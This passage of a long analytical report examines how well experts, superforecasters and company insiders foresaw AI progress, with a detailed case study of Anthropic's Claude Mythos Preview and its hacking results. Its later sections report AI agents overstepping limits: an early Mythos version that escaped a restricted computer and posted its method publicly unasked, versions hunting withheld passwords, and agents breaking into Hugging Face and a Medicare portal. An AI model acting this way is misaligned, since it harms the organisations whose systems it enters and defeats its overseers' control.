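| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were surprised, the superforecasters more so. But across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow. The experts predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. If specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields, the AI experts may have been closer because of that optimism rather than because they knew something the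 superforecasters didn't.

Steinhardt thinks some experts may also have done better than superforecasters simply because they had heard of a recent result. In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, around the time Minerva reached 50%. He thinks they had failed to take Minerva's score into account.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, as well as members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. At 80% success, the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast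 for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The figure was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. METR must have measured the model before publishing, so for part of the survey its staff knew that the public's median was too low.

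All three median forecasts were behind the trend, whether or not the model was ahead of it. The longest time horizon METR measured at 50% success had grown a little over fourfold in the year to December 2025. If the 80% horizon had grown at that pace from 1.5 hours in April, it would have reached about 4.1 hours by the end of December.

The groups disagreed more about the longer term. The median forecast for when an AI system would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. At METR's 2025 pace, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 would grow to eight hours in about eight months. The forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but if the pace held, even the superforecasters would be surprised.

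Changes of mind are another rough measure of surprise. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked people how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters had started lower than the experts, and the public had started lowest. The public's small change could mean that nothing in those nine months had surprised them or that they had not been following AI.

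### The 2025 Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the contest's six problems under exam conditions, without tools or internet access. It scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade each proof. Google DeepMind got the same score with a version of Gemini, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its work.

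People at very different distances from the work had said beforehand how likely this was.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Winter of 2021–22 | 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Winter of 2021–22 | At least 16% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
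| An OpenAI researcher outside the team | About May 2025 | Under 33% |

Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in a public debate about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress that people could foresee from trends, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only slightly. He gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. By the same reasoning, the odds favour the experts over the superforecasters by a little under four to one. Nobody in the table gave the result more than a 50% chance.

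The last forecast should have been the easiest, since it was made inside the winning company about two months before the contest. Noam Brown, a member of the OpenAI team, recalled it in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. When Brown offered to bet on gold, his colleague answered that there was "really no chance" and said he would happily take two-to-one odds against it. The colleague then declined to bet because he thought it would be bad for morale.

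Alexander Wei, who led the work, told the interviewer that in his first week at OpenAI he had thought Olympiad gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". He had been even more cautious in 2021, when Steinhardt, then his doctoral supervisor, asked him to forecast progress by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. A model passed that score within a year, and Wei announced the Olympiad result in July 2025.

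The core team had three people. Brown said Wei did most of the work, though they relied on training and computing systems that others at OpenAI had built. The ideas started to come together about six months before the contest, and the final push lasted about two months. Brown recalled a fair amount of scepticism from colleagues about a new technique Wei had proposed, even after it began to show strong results. The team was encouraged by progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as proofs several pages long. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, said that a month or two before the contest they still felt the model had to improve quite a bit.

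On the day of the announcement, Brown wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else, but that this result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the statement. Brown had a reason to stress the surprise, because it made the achievement sound more impressive. His story about the refused bet supports the statement with a specific example, but he told it after he had turned out to be right, and people tell such stories less often about projects that failed.

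By his account, outsiders are normally surprised by abilities the company already knows about, but this time most of the company was surprised too, because the method was new and few people had worked on it. Wei's team knew the method was promising some months before its colleagues did. The public learned the score itself only days after the team, though OpenAI kept the model unreleased.

Google's parallel result makes it less likely that OpenAI was just lucky with one idea. Google had scored 28 points in 2024, using a more specialised system and far more time than students get. In 2025 it arranged for the Olympiad to grade its work officially, so its researchers presumably thought they had a good chance of gold. An outsider could also have seen the 28 points as a sign that gold was close, but other public evidence suggested it was not. Grok 4, a new general-purpose model from xAI, scored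 only 11.9% on the 2025 problems, and prediction markets gave gold a low probability.

### Company staff and other experts

Individual recollections can't show how well company staff forecast in general. For that, a survey has to question them and other experts as separate groups, and at least two surveys have recruited company staff this way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its 339 experts included 76 from the AI industry, alongside computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on 68 forecasts that bear on the speed of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 5%. They concluded that the groups did not differ systematically.

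This is weaker evidence about insiders than it sounds. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of a wider set of leading AI developers made up 18% of those the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered, possibly because the best informed were the least free to take part. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers more weight to compensate, but that helps only if the staff who answered and those who didn't hold similar views.

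A sample of 20 is also too small to reveal anything but a very large difference. Suppose half of those 20 people expected rapid progress on some question, compared with 30% of the 263 experts outside the industry. A standard statistical test would detect that difference less than half the time.

The questions gave insiders little advantage. Murphy and colleagues asked about topics such as electricity use, driverless taxis and sales of new drugs, mostly in 2030 or 2040. Knowing an unreleased model's scores helps with forecasts for the next six months, but it is little help in forecasting driverless taxis in 2030.

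Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, recruited 27 people from companies that build or apply the most advanced models. In most of their analysis, they group these people with 25 policy specialists as "AI experts". Their questions are about the economy in 2030 and 2050, so nobody can score the answers yet.

No published survey appears to have asked staff at the leading companies and outside experts the same question about an upcoming model and then scored both groups. We therefore don't know whether the typical employee foresees new abilities better than a well-informed outsider, or by how much. Shlegeris's estimate of a 2.5-month head start is still an informed guess. A survey of both groups would be fairly easy to run if companies let their staff answer confidentially and the organisers published the forecasts only after the model's release.

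The heads of AI companies make public forecasts that can be too optimistic. Murphy and colleagues quote Musk saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. By any ordinary reading, that did not happen. Readers who discount such claims as salesmanship will sometimes be right, which makes it harder for them to recognise an accurate warning from the same people.

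### How well public trends worked

The 2022 tournament gives some support to the idea that outsiders who extended public trends were less surprised than credentialed experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a simple rule, which assumed that each trend would continue, beat the individual forecasters, and that even the median of all their forecasts didn't outperform it. However, this result covers all 38 questions, including many about rare events and slow-moving quantities. A rule that assumed no change also beat the individuals, but it would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks.

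Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes closer to testing the idea on AI alone. It reports a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
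|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

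These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2021. Two were almost exactly right, and respondents correctly expected large gains on all five benchmarks. But according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered later had a much easier question. No group of senior experts answered the same questions, so the survey isn't evidence that its young enthusiasts forecast better than senior experts.

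Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny that would follow. Simply extending the trend would have helped.

On SWE-bench Verified, relying on trends instead led forecasters to overestimate progress. Respondents reasoned that scores that start climbing steeply usually keep rising until they near the maximum, and the median forecast was seven points too high. On RE-Bench, some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the highest average score theoretically possible. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters had also overestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on images altered to fool them.

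Extending the trend gave too low a figure for revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Although the survey's starting figure was out of date, even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters did worst on MATH. In 2021, its creators had observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods, not just larger models. Extending that trend would have given a score in the single digits for 2022. Another public trend pointed the right way. A reader of Steinhardt's first report noted that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. But the reader admitted to already knowing the MATH result, and nothing in 2021 showed which trend MATH would follow.

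Forecasters who did well seem to have shared habits more than credentials. They kept up with published results, wrote down numbers and allowed for large errors. Steinhardt had seen AI researchers underestimate progress in casual conversation, and was surprised by how much better they did when they made formal forecasts with some money at stake. Forecasters who build on trends may also have less to revise. The AI Futures Project, which bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had moved only slightly earlier. This shows that recent progress was close to what the group had expected, but its main forecasts are about systems that don't exist yet.

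Respondents did worse on questions with no series of scores to extend. At the start of 2025, the median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Medium to High during the year, which it did. Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, but meaningful help to novices was enough for a High rating. OpenAI's June warning about biology came five months after the survey closed.

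## One case in full: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic, a British government institute and several other testers have published enough about it to show roughly who knew what and when.

### From first use to announcement

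Anthropic has not said when it finished pretraining the model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company wrote that early indications during training had pointed to very strong general capabilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of an early version's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it was worried that the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. Staff began using that version on 24 February. Anthropic says the early versions it used internally predated some of its most effective training measures, so training continued after that date.

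Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect the same day. Under that policy, the company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, but the last report before the April announcement discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best.

Anthropic's security researchers then tested Mythos Preview for about a month before the announcement. During that month, the company wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6 but not of Mythos Preview, which staff were already using. Whether the people who wrote the sentence knew this depends on how early in March the new model's first attacks succeeded, and Anthropic has not published that date.

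Two traces of the model reached the public on 26 March. Miraflow, an AI company, says an accidental leak through a misconfigured publishing system happened that day, though its blog post gets the date of the official announcement wrong by a day. The same day, the makers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, published a security notice about a serious flaw and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". A sceptical blog post by flyingpenguin, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, pointed out that the credit could equally have meant Opus 4.6, which Carlini had used for an earlier paper. According to an update to the post, he has since confirmed that it was Mythos Preview, which readers of the notice could not have known in March.

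| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | Anthropic employees |
| Early March | Security testing begins | A small team at Anthropic |
| 26 March | FreeBSD notice; reported leak | The public, in fragments |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | Everyone |
| April | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its first test | Everyone |
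| 8 May | METR publishes its time horizon | Everyone |
| May | The UK institute publishes results for a newer checkpoint | Everyone |

The public waited 42 days from the first wide internal use, or about a month from the start of the security tests. Shlegeris estimated one month in his comparison of lead times, which is close to the second figure.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model to hack

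An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owners never intended. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's own security write-up, came out on the day of the announcement. It compared how often the new model and Opus 4.6 could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times.

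The system card describes this test as 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. If the 181 successes come from those attempts, the success rate was 72%. The testers had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who gets this far. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

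Another test gave partial credit. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each run causes, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Over roughly 7,000 starting points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, and that they "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The arithmetic behind sudden jumps under strict scoring shows how a general gain in reliability could produce a dangerous skill that nobody had aimed for. If an exploit took 20 steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 70% to 95% would raise its chance of completing the exploit from under 0.1% to about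 36%.

Carlini and colleagues made a narrower claim than the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all. Training on ordinary programming probably includes a good deal of finding and fixing bugs. Anthropic has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check even the narrower claim.

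Anthropic has published no pre-training forecast of the Firefox score. The partial-credit test is the next best evidence, and it would have given little warning, because Anthropic's two strongest earlier models had both stalled at tier 3. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, published in May, that in internal testing they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete one.

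Outsiders could check few of the findings at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. The team therefore published hashes of several reports it was keeping secret. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to produce a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of informing the affected software maker. Anyone can then check the report against its hash to confirm that it existed in April. A developer could use the same method to prove that it had made a forecast before training, without revealing the forecast at the time.

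### Results from outside testers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed outside tests. The first set, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, included capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker starts by exploring the network and has to complete 32 linked steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each got ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

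The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked some of the usual security tools, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. In another outside test, reported in Anthropic's system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

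These results may still understate the model's ability. The average number of steps kept rising up to the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

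Going from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that simulation before. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change the estimate of what it can do. The answer to when a company knew about Mythos Preview's abilities therefore depends on which checkpoint is meant.

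METR and Epoch AI also tested the model before the announcement. On 8 May, METR published the time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success that exceeded the public's forecast for the whole of 2026. It put the time horizon at 50% success at 16 hours or more. To estimate the 50% horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of even the longest tasks, there is little data to locate that point, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

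Even figures within the measurable range are imprecise. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave the horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also explained that horizons are counted in human working time, so a horizon of several hours doesn't mean a model can work alone for that long.

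### Early access and the official response

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a selected group access to the finished model so that its members could repair their software before attackers got a similar tool. The group included Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations for open-source software. Several members, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop their own AI models.

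Before 7 April, Anthropic shared early versions with a few pilot users and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to assess hacking, weapons, manipulation and the risk of losing control of it. Anthropic has not published when each group got access, so how far ahead of the public they were is unknown. The lead was at most six weeks if nobody outside received the model before Anthropic's own staff did.

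People outside these groups could read the results but not use the model. The maintainers of a small piece of software might first hear of the model's abilities when they received a report of a flaw. Anthropic was sending these reports slowly because security contractors checked each serious one by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed.

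The official response in Britain was mostly advice. AISI told organisations that more models with similar abilities were likely, and urged them to install updates promptly, restrict access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also directed them to a National Cyber Security Centre scheme. This advice would have been sensible without Mythos Preview, so the early warning mainly gave them a reason to follow it sooner.

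Rival developers were probably less surprised. On announcement day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for restricted release. AISI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten, the same as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint AISI had tested. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, so its staff must already have seen strong hacking results from their own models.

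### Ahead of one trend and close to another

AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its internal estimate had shortened to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above both trends. AISI couldn't say whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

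Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws that someone has already identified.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is presumably easier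 than finding it in a large program. When curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview on their heavily checked software, which had already been through several AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objected more broadly. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, he wrote that the model was "tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence", and that it wasn't even better at biology than its predecessor. Anthropic's tests only partly support him. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but it did better at designing biological sequences and at helping people plan laboratory work on a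 virus.

Some measures of general ability show a small change, such as METR's horizons, which cover software work and so are broader than hacking. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. But adding one model to a trend fitted through many rarely changes the slope much, even if that model is well above the line.

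Anthropic's own index of general ability shows a larger change. The index is adapted from Epoch AI's and based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company split the series. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, that the error bars were large, and that a different choice of benchmarks could change the result.

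A model can be far ahead on hacking and only slightly ahead overall because a general index averages many fields. In a hypothetical index of ten equally weighted fields, each field normally gains 10 points a year. Half a year after the previous model, a new model gains the expected 5 points in nine fields and 30 in hacking. Its average gain is 7.5 points, which puts it three months ahead of the general trend, but it is two and a half years ahead in hacking. A network administrator would have good reason to be alarmed, even though someone who wanted help with an essay would notice little.

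People also compared different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, METR's time horizon also came from the early version, while Anthropic's index used the April one. The blog had predicted about 40 hours for the April version, far beyond what METR could measure. The evidence that Mythos Preview was close to trend may therefore partly describe a weaker model than the one Anthropic announced.

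### Who was surprised by what

Anthropic kept the model's general strength private from February to April. Its staff had noticed that strength during training and took it seriously enough to hold an unprecedented 24-hour review before anyone used the model widely. The company attributes the recent acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers, whom it interviewed, and it shared further details only with outside reviewers. Those researchers probably expected a strong model before outsiders had any reason to. Anthropic has published no forecast from before training, so it is unknown whether they expected one this strong.

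Anthropic probably didn't foresee the model's ability to write exploits at first. Its previous models almost never managed it, and the company says it didn't set out to teach the skill. That account comes from Anthropic itself, which can gain from claiming surprise. Marcus's view that Anthropic tuned the model to particular tasks would imply more foresight, but he offered no evidence about how the company trained it. After the March tests showed the ability, Anthropic took up to a month to disclose it. It had a good reason for some of that delay, because it was arranging for partners to start repairing their software first.

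Most people had overlooked AI's ability to find flaws. Carlini's February paper had already documented more than 500 confirmed flaws that he found with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. In December, OpenAI had published steeply rising hacking scores and warned of further gains. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes Carlini describing a sharp rise in the number of bugs he was finding with Mythos Preview, so the new model evidently made a difference even to an expert who had been using its predecessor. The earlier publications gave a careful reader enough evidence to expect that AI systems would soon find many serious flaws, but no reason to expect that the next model would also turn those flaws into working attacks most of the time.

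Some of the model's behaviour surprised Anthropic even after it had started using the model. In a test, researchers asked an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the experimenter. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Other early versions searched for passwords that staff had deliberately kept from them. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how much risk such behaviour posed when it first gave these versions to its staff. Its automated tests had not revealed the risk because they could not easily imitate long working sessions on networked computers.

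## Cases in which developers were surprised by their own systems

Anthropic learned how Mythos Preview behaved in long working sessions only after its staff had started using it. Other developers have made similar discoveries about their own systems, and the public record of a few cases shows who was surprised and by what. Again, what people did or wrote before they knew the outcome is stronger evidence than what a named person recalls afterwards. Unnamed sources are weaker still, because readers can't tell how close they were to the work.

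The table grades seven cases by how well the evidence shows that the people in the second column were really surprised.

| Case | Who was surprised | What surprised them | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI's staff | Public demand | Named executives' recollections and a staff betting pool | Good |
| Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | Users, and probably OpenAI | An ability of a model already on sale | A published experiment, but nothing on what OpenAI knew | Good for users, weak for OpenAI |
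| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | Staff at US companies | A rival's model | One well-connected researcher's judgement | Weak |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | Its own agents' conduct | Dated accounts of what both companies did | Strong |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Its own models' conduct | Anthropic's own account | Fair |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI and the Australian government | An agent's conduct | Government correspondence tabled in parliament | Good |
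| Unreleased models, 2026 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | The models' abilities | Unnamed sources | Weak |

### ChatGPT's reception

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the company had started building it early that year. GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and one team hoped to correct this with reinforcement learning. A chatbot suited the method because people's replies would indicate when it had done well.

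The first testers of ChatGPT were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data, and it released the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Brockman admitted that he had doubted it would work. In a Forbes interview that Willison (2025) quotes, he said of the staff, "None of us were that enamored by it."

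Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a pool in which employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, which was at least ten times too low. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said afterwards that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. The account of the pool comes from one unnamed employee, but it describes guesses made before the outcome was known, and it matches what the executives said under their own names.

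The surprise was about demand, since OpenAI's staff already knew what the model could do. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* quotes Liam Fedus, a scientist at the company, as saying that they hadn't wanted "to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Former and current employees quoted anonymously in Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* said that some colleagues saw state-of-the-art systems every day and thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about three months before ChatGPT's release, which probably made the older model look even duller. Meta's recent record was also discouraging, since its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and it had withdrawn another project, Galactica, after three days.

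The public was instead surprised by how well a computer could now write and converse. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 before it offered everyone a free chat window, but most people had overlooked the capability. Knowing about it didn't help anyone predict the public's response. Buck Shlegeris says he was among the people who had already talked to such chatbots and were surprised anyway.

OpenAI was still surprised by demand in March 2025, when it had more than two years of data on how quickly people took up its products. That month it added an image generator that could imitate the films of Hayao Miyazaki, and a million people signed up to ChatGPT in one hour. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was stunned by what he called "biblical demand".

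### An ability found after release

People can miss a model's abilities because they don't know what to say to it, a problem ChatGPT's first testers had. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer greatly improved a later version's scores.

The method uses two prompts. Suppose the question is how many pencils a school has left if it buys 12 boxes of 8 and hands out 50. The first prompt contains the question and the extra sentence, and the model writes out that 12 times 8 is 96 and 96 minus 50 is 46. The second prompt contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase asking for the final answer. Without the extra sentence, the model tends to give a number immediately, so it has to do both calculations at once. When it writes out the steps,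 each one is easy, and it can use the earlier results in the text.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Kojima and colleagues added the same sentence to the prompt for every task, including working out dates and following objects as people swapped them around. Researchers had already raised scores by putting worked solutions in the prompt, but this method needed no examples.

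Ordinary testing elicited too little of the model's ability. Anyone who tested it that way would have reported about 10% on GSM8K and might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't do school mathematics.

The experiment is strong evidence that users had missed an ability, but it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI, because Kojima and colleagues worked at the University of Tokyo and Google. OpenAI probably didn't know that one sentence could nearly quadruple its customers' scores on mathematics problems, since it would have had a good commercial reason to tell them. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model in these results to follow instructions, so some of the ability may have come from that training. The original 2020 model might have gained much less from the same sentence.

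### Rivals' staff as outsiders

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. Shlegeris writes that it was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees had no more access to DeepSeek's checkpoints than a journalist did, so their surprise doesn't show whether DeepSeek's own researchers were surprised.

Rivals can sometimes infer a competitor's progress from their own models, but they have to guess its resources and methods. Shlegeris thinks that developers of freely downloadable models have probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can let a developer catch up faster than its supply of chips would suggest, which may be one reason American staff underestimated these developers' progress. His remark that the staff were surprised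 is a single sentence with no survey behind it, so it is weak evidence of how many were surprised or by how much.

### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several companies found that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had gained access to other organisations' computers. It is unusually clear when each party learned of the three best-documented incidents.

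| Incident | Agents gained access | Developer learned | Affected organisation learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | July, with a peak on 11–13 July | 20 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, when Anthropic contacted them | 30 July |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | 24 September |

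Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then wrote to the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune (2026) dates this message to 17 July, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, to 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own.

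That message is better evidence that OpenAI did not suspect its own agents than anything the company said later. If it had suspected them, it would have had little to gain from drawing the victim's attention to itself.

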